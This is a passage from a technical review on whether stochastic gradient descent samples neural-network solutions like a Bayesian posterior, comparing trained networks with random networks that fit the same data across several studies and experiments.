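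Their tests of the diffusion model itself cover more networks, including language models with up to 33 million parameters. In most of them, a power law described the movement of the parameters very well. However, they calculate s from the measured exponent and λ, so the fit does not test the formula that connects the three. The theory also does not cover Adam, and in their experiments the movement of parameters trained with Adam showed no strong correlation with λ.

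### An open question in 2026

In a September 2026 survey, Levine calls the link between singular learning theory and gradient descent "a central open question". The theory gives precise results for Bayesian prediction, but those results don't settle whether its geometry also predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

Larsson identifies several gaps. Singular learning theory describes what happens as the number of examples grows, and its coefficients come from the expected loss on new data. The theory of Langevin dynamics describes what happens as the learning rate shrinks, on the loss for one fixed dataset. The minima of these two losses can have different shapes, and no theorem yet connects them. Larsson's method does not extend directly to noise whose covariance is proportional to the curvature, because the long-run density then no longer has the form e^(−U ÷ T). It also does not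 cover parameters that are close to a minimum but not at one, where training of a large network often stops.

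## Trained networks compared with random networks that fit the same data

Experiments can test more directly whether gradient descent favours solutions with more volume in parameter space. Researchers train many networks on a dataset, collect random networks that also fit it, and compare the two groups. If training is equivalent to sampling from a posterior, the groups should look alike.

### How guess and check samples a posterior

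Guess and check draws all of a network's parameters at random, and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly.

An extension of the earlier toy network shows why guess and check samples from a posterior. The extended network outputs a × b × x₁ + c × x₂, where a, b and c can each be −1, 0 or 1. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a target of 1. Seven of the 27 parameter settings fit this example. Five of them compute the function x₂ and two compute x₁, so guess and check ends with x₂ in 5/7 of its runs and x₁ in 2/7.

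Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The distribution of random parameters is the prior, and it gives the two functions probabilities of 5/27 and 2/27. The likelihood is 1 for a function that fits the data and 0 for any other. Dividing each probability by their total, 7/27, gives posterior probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7. The data eliminate functions but do not change the odds between those that remain, so the preference for x₂ comes entirely from the prior.

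The average number of draws needed is 1 divided by the probability that a random network fits the data. In this example, that is about four draws. The number grows very quickly with more data. A function that labels images by coin flips has one chance in 65,536 of fitting 16 images from two classes, and about one in 4.3 billion of fitting 32.

Guess and check is also the natural test of the volume hypothesis, the claim that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that predict new data well take up far more volume than those that predict badly. The hypothesis concerns only the networks, so it could be true even if SGD did not sample in proportion to volume.

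Most of the experiments compare average test accuracy, which is a weaker check than comparing distributions over functions. Suppose one learner always misclassifies the first of ten test images, and another misclassifies one of the ten at random. Both are 90% accurate, but they misclassify the same image only a tenth of the time. Equal accuracy therefore cannot establish that SGD samples the posterior, though a clear difference in accuracy can rule it out, because equal distributions would have equal averages.

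### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues compared distributions over functions, treating two networks as the same function if they label a small test set identically. In their main experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The test set had 100 MNIST images, which can be labeled in 2^100, or about 10^30, ways.

A network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units was trained from a million random starts. Each run stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. The share of runs that ended with a given function is an estimate of the probability that SGD finds that function.

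Guess and check could not fit 10,000 images, so they estimated the posterior with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks. They drew a million functions from the process's posterior and counted how often each one appeared.

The two sets of frequencies were very similar. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both. For these functions, the two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average probability over all 10^30 functions is 10^−30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

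Mingard and colleagues found strong correlations in other settings too, including:

- fully connected and convolutional networks on photographs of clothing
- an LSTM, a type of network that processes sequences, on film reviews
- a small network on radar measurements of the ionosphere
- Adam and three other variants of SGD

Increasing the number of training images from 1,000 to 20,000 made the agreement much closer.

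Methods with similar accuracy can still produce different functions, so comparing their distributions over functions is more informative. Mingard and colleagues sampled functions from the tangent-kernel model, which describes gradient descent at infinite width with tiny steps. These functions had an average error of 1.69%, close to the posterior's 1.61%, but they accounted for only 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of SGD's.

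### Why the functions might agree

Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD's results could resemble the posterior even if SGD is not a precise sampler, because the volumes of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude. If one function has 10^20 times the volume of another, and SGD is biased towards the smaller one by a factor of 1,000, the first is still 10^17 times as likely. The argument requires only that large regions be easier to reach, not that training settle into a stationary distribution.

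If this explanation is right, agreement should be worse when the volumes are more alike, and an experiment with wrong labels supports this. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's, so about three quarters of the SGD runs ended with functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

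The agreement on clean data may also be easier to achieve than the number of functions suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, both for SGD and for the posterior. The probability of each of the 10^30 functions is therefore approximately a product of 100 factors, one per image. If SGD and the posterior misclassify each image at similar rates, they will also give each function a similar probability. Agreement on which images are difficult is still informative, but it requires matching only about 100 numbers, not 10^30.

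### The differences that they call second order

A posterior depends on the prior, the likelihood and the data, but not on the batch size. The results of training do depend on it. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues measured these average test errors on the even-or-odd task:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
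| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

At most one of the first three rows can match the posterior's average error. With squared error as the loss, the trend reversed and larger batches gave better results. Among the optimisers, Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second order because they are small compared with the range of probabilities, which spans hundreds of orders of magnitude. The term is reasonable when explaining why large networks predict new data well at all, but an error rate that more than doubles is a large effect for someone choosing between training methods.

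### Weaknesses of the Gaussian-process estimate

The posterior in these experiments is for infinitely wide networks, but the trained networks had finite width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used fairly wide layers to reduce this mismatch, and cite evidence that the Gaussian process approximates the prior of finite networks well.

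The estimate also required a choice of likelihood. Squared error let Mingard and colleagues sample exactly from the Gaussian-process posterior, but it treats the labels as numbers with a little normal noise, whereas guess and check uses a likelihood of 1 or 0.

The experiments with cross-entropy loss did use the likelihood of 1 or 0. The posterior then has no exact formula, so the experiments approximated it with a Gaussian, using a method called expectation propagation. This method tends to underestimate the probabilities, so all the estimates for a given system were multiplied by a constant to make them sum to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. After this correction, the comparison tests only relative probabilities.

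In these experiments, posterior probabilities were also calculated only for functions that training had found, so the comparison could not reveal a probable function that training missed. The experiments with squared error are better evidence because their two samples were independent.

### Guess and check with up to 32 images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided the Gaussian process by running guess and check on real networks with very few training images. They also tested Pattern Search, a gradient-free method that tries changes to the parameters and keeps those that lower the loss. Both methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good predictions do not depend on gradient descent.

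Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that the starting parameters had put SGD at a disadvantage. They gave a small convolutional network 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and used each method to collect 2,000 networks that fitted all 16. When they drew each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller parameters in wide layers, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check did not improve.

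The reason is that large parameters produce large logits. If the correct class's logit is ahead by 1, the gradient of the log loss with respect to that lead has size 0.27. If larger parameters increase the lead to 10, the gradient has size only 0.000045. A network with large parameters therefore almost stops learning once it gets the training labels right, even if some images are very close to the boundary between the classes. Guess and check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer of these ReLU networks by a positive number does not change which class has the higher logit.

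Chiang and colleagues had also compared networks with the same normalised loss. The loss must be normalised because scaling up the outputs of a network that fits the data reduces its log loss without changing its answers. Chiang's group divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices. Peleg and Hein argue that this is misleading for networks of different widths, and divide instead by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input. Random networks improve with width when the first normalised loss is held fixed, but get worse when the second is. Peleg and Hein therefore base their main conclusions on test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

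Another of their experiments tests Bayesian sampling particularly directly. They took networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the data, and trained them further with SGD. Accuracy rose in almost every case. A method that samples from a posterior leaves the distribution unchanged when it starts from posterior samples, so SGD was not sampling from this posterior.

SGD could still be closer to a different posterior, one based on log loss. Under the likelihood of 1 or 0, all networks that fit the labels are equally good, but SGD was minimising log loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in the right answers. If two networks fit the labels with total log losses of 0.1 and 5, guess and check treats them the same, while a posterior based on log loss favours the first by a factor of 134 before the prior is taken into account.

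### Posterior samples at full scale

Methods that move step by step through parameter space can handle far more data than guess and check. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameters as the position of a particle rolling over the loss surface. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, follows its path using gradients from all the data, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for numerical errors. Given enough time, the method samples from the exact posterior of a finite network, but their runs took far too much computation for ordinary use.

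Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of these samples gave better results than either a single network trained by SGD or a deep ensemble. The ensemble's predictions were about as close to the posterior average as those of SGLD, and closer than those of a standard variational method. The posterior average did surprisingly badly on test data that differed from the training data.

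These comparisons use averaged predictions, which can be much more accurate than those of the individual networks. If 70% of posterior samples label each test image correctly, a single sample is 70% accurate on average, but a majority vote of many samples is right every time. The posterior average can therefore be accurate even though guess and check, which returns one sample per run, has poor accuracy. The average's accuracy also does not show that a single SGD run behaves like a posterior sample.

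### Measuring volume with methods from physics

Later work has measured the volume of good and bad solutions without averaging their predictions. Physicists call the logarithm of the number or volume of states with a given property an entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated this entropy for a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the parameter settings with no training errors, those occupying the most volume had very high test accuracy, and their accuracy rose with the number of layers.

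Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They treated training as a problem in molecular simulation and estimated how volume is distributed over training loss and test performance. The journal version (2026) reports that, at low training loss, the states with the most volume generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks and, in one example, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

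This result supports the volume hypothesis, but it is evidence against the claim that SGD samples in a Bayesian way. If SGD sampled networks in proportion to volume, it would perform as well as the typical low-loss network, but it performed worse.

### Training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images

Peleg and Hein found that random networks that fit the training data performed worse than networks trained with SGD when there were up to 32 training images. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that the random networks performed as well or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko tested whether the amount of data explains the disagreement.

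The experiments used convolutional networks in which every parameter is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of networks. The base network has 75,958 parameters, a deeper version has 76,282 and a wider version has 151,862. The networks sorted images of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes, with 10,000 test images.

To count the networks, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy:

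1. Begin with the same estimate for every combination.
2. Flip a few parameters at random, usually between three and nine, and compute the new network's accuracies.
3. Move to the new network with probability (estimate for the old combination) ÷ (estimate for the new one), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor, which starts at e.
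5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, reduce the factor to its square root and continue.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among networks that do not fit the data, because they far outnumber those that do. Here, each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes further visits less likely. If one combination contains a thousand times as many networks as another, the visits even out only when its estimate is a thousand times as high. To save time, Pakman and colleagues allowed at most five training errors and limited each search to a range of 10 percentage points in test accuracy, but the longest run still took 645 hours.

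For the networks without training errors, the counts had a sharp peak at one test accuracy. A random network that fits the data would almost certainly be close to this peak, so Pakman and colleagues took it as the accuracy of random sampling. They compared it with SGD and with gradient descent on the full training set. The table gives the lead of each method over random sampling, in percentage points:

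| Data and network | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 | Full gradient, 30 | Full gradient, 300 | Full gradient, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
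| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The lead shrank in all 12 comparisons from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four. Three of the four increases were about one point or less, which is small given that SGD's accuracy often varied by several points between runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the volume of solutions matters more as data accumulate. Random networks that fit the data also became more alike in accuracy as the number of images grew.

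But we should partly expect the lead in percentage points to shrink as both methods improve, since neither can exceed 100%. The ratio of the random networks' errors to gradient descent's fell with more images for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST, but rose for all three on MNIST. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times as many with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%). So whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks on MNIST depends on how we measure it.

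Gradient descent was still at least five points more accurate in every comparison with 600 images. Since accuracy differed, the distributions over functions must have differed too. Predicting a match at larger sizes would mean extrapolating from these results. The binary parameters also complicate the comparison, because the training method kept continuous parameters and converted them to −1 or 1 for predictions. Ordinary networks might not show the same trend.

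### Width and depth

If a change in architecture affects trained networks and random networks differently, the training method must have an effect of its own. Peleg and Hein applied this reasoning to three types of network. Making the networks wider improved SGD but left guess and check about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Making them deeper harmed guess and check, and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged. They attribute this to the architecture, and add that depth may well help when there are more data.

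Other studies of random networks disagree about both effects:

| Study | Random networks when wider | Random networks when deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | about the same | worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | better in 5 of 6 cases | better in 3 of 6 cases |
| Zhang | not reported | better |

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study a simpler problem, matrix factorisation. The network is a product of matrices, and the learner has to infer an unknown matrix from partial information about it. They prove that guess and check gets worse as the matrices become wider, but improves as their number grows.

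A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second row. If the matrix is rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 6. When the factors of a random product are very wide, each entry of the product is a sum of many terms and the entries become almost independent, so the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth. A product of many random matrices, by contrast, is usually close to rank one, so a random product that fits the known entries will tend to have a fourth entry near 6. Depth helps here because the true matrix is rank one, and it could hurt if the true matrix were far from rank one.

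Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that random sampling can work in deep ReLU networks with continuous parameters. They draw parameters uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit the data, and assume that some smaller network could also explain the data. If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n training examples, the probability of a wrong prediction is at most roughly

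w × d × W × D ÷ n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants.

The proof counts the ways to embed the small network in the large one. A ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any values. Suppose the small network has 5 units per layer and the large one has 100. Of the 10,000 weights between two hidden layers, the 9,500 from the 95 inactive units are free. The other 500 can vary slightly without changing the output much. A very large volume of parameter settings therefore gives nearly the same function as the small network. A function that needs most of the units leaves far fewer weights free.

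Random networks can do well even when they must fit some wrong labels. With m wrong labels, the limit rises by roughly W × d × m ÷ n. The proof adds a few extra units that correct the output only very close to the wrongly labelled examples, so predictions elsewhere stay the same.

Madhow and Wang's result is compatible with the one on wide matrix products. Their limit rises with W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes uninformative in very wide networks. They also do not compare random sampling with SGD. Their theorem shows that volume alone is enough for good predictions in some cases, but SGD could predict better there or find different functions.

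### The volume around one trained network

Counting all the networks that fit the data is impossible at the scale of a language model, but we can estimate the volume of parameter space around a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose do this in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025). They choose random directions from the trained parameters, measure how far they can move in each before the network's behaviour changes by more than a set tolerance, and combine these distances into a volume. The local learning coefficient describes how this volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

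A few rare directions can account for most of the volume. In 1,000 dimensions, a direction that extends 10% further than another contributes 1.1^1000, or about 10^41, times as much volume. A random sample of directions will usually miss the longest ones, so the volume estimate is often far too low. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate with gradient information that optimisers such as Adam already collect, which helps identify directions in which the network can move further.

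They found that the volume shrinks while a language model trains, and that it is smaller around networks that fit their training data but predict new data badly. Both findings fit the idea that simpler behaviour takes up more volume. But the method measures only the volume near one solution, and the same function may also occur in distant parts of parameter space. It also does not measure how often training reaches each region, so it cannot show whether SGD samples regions in proportion to their volume.
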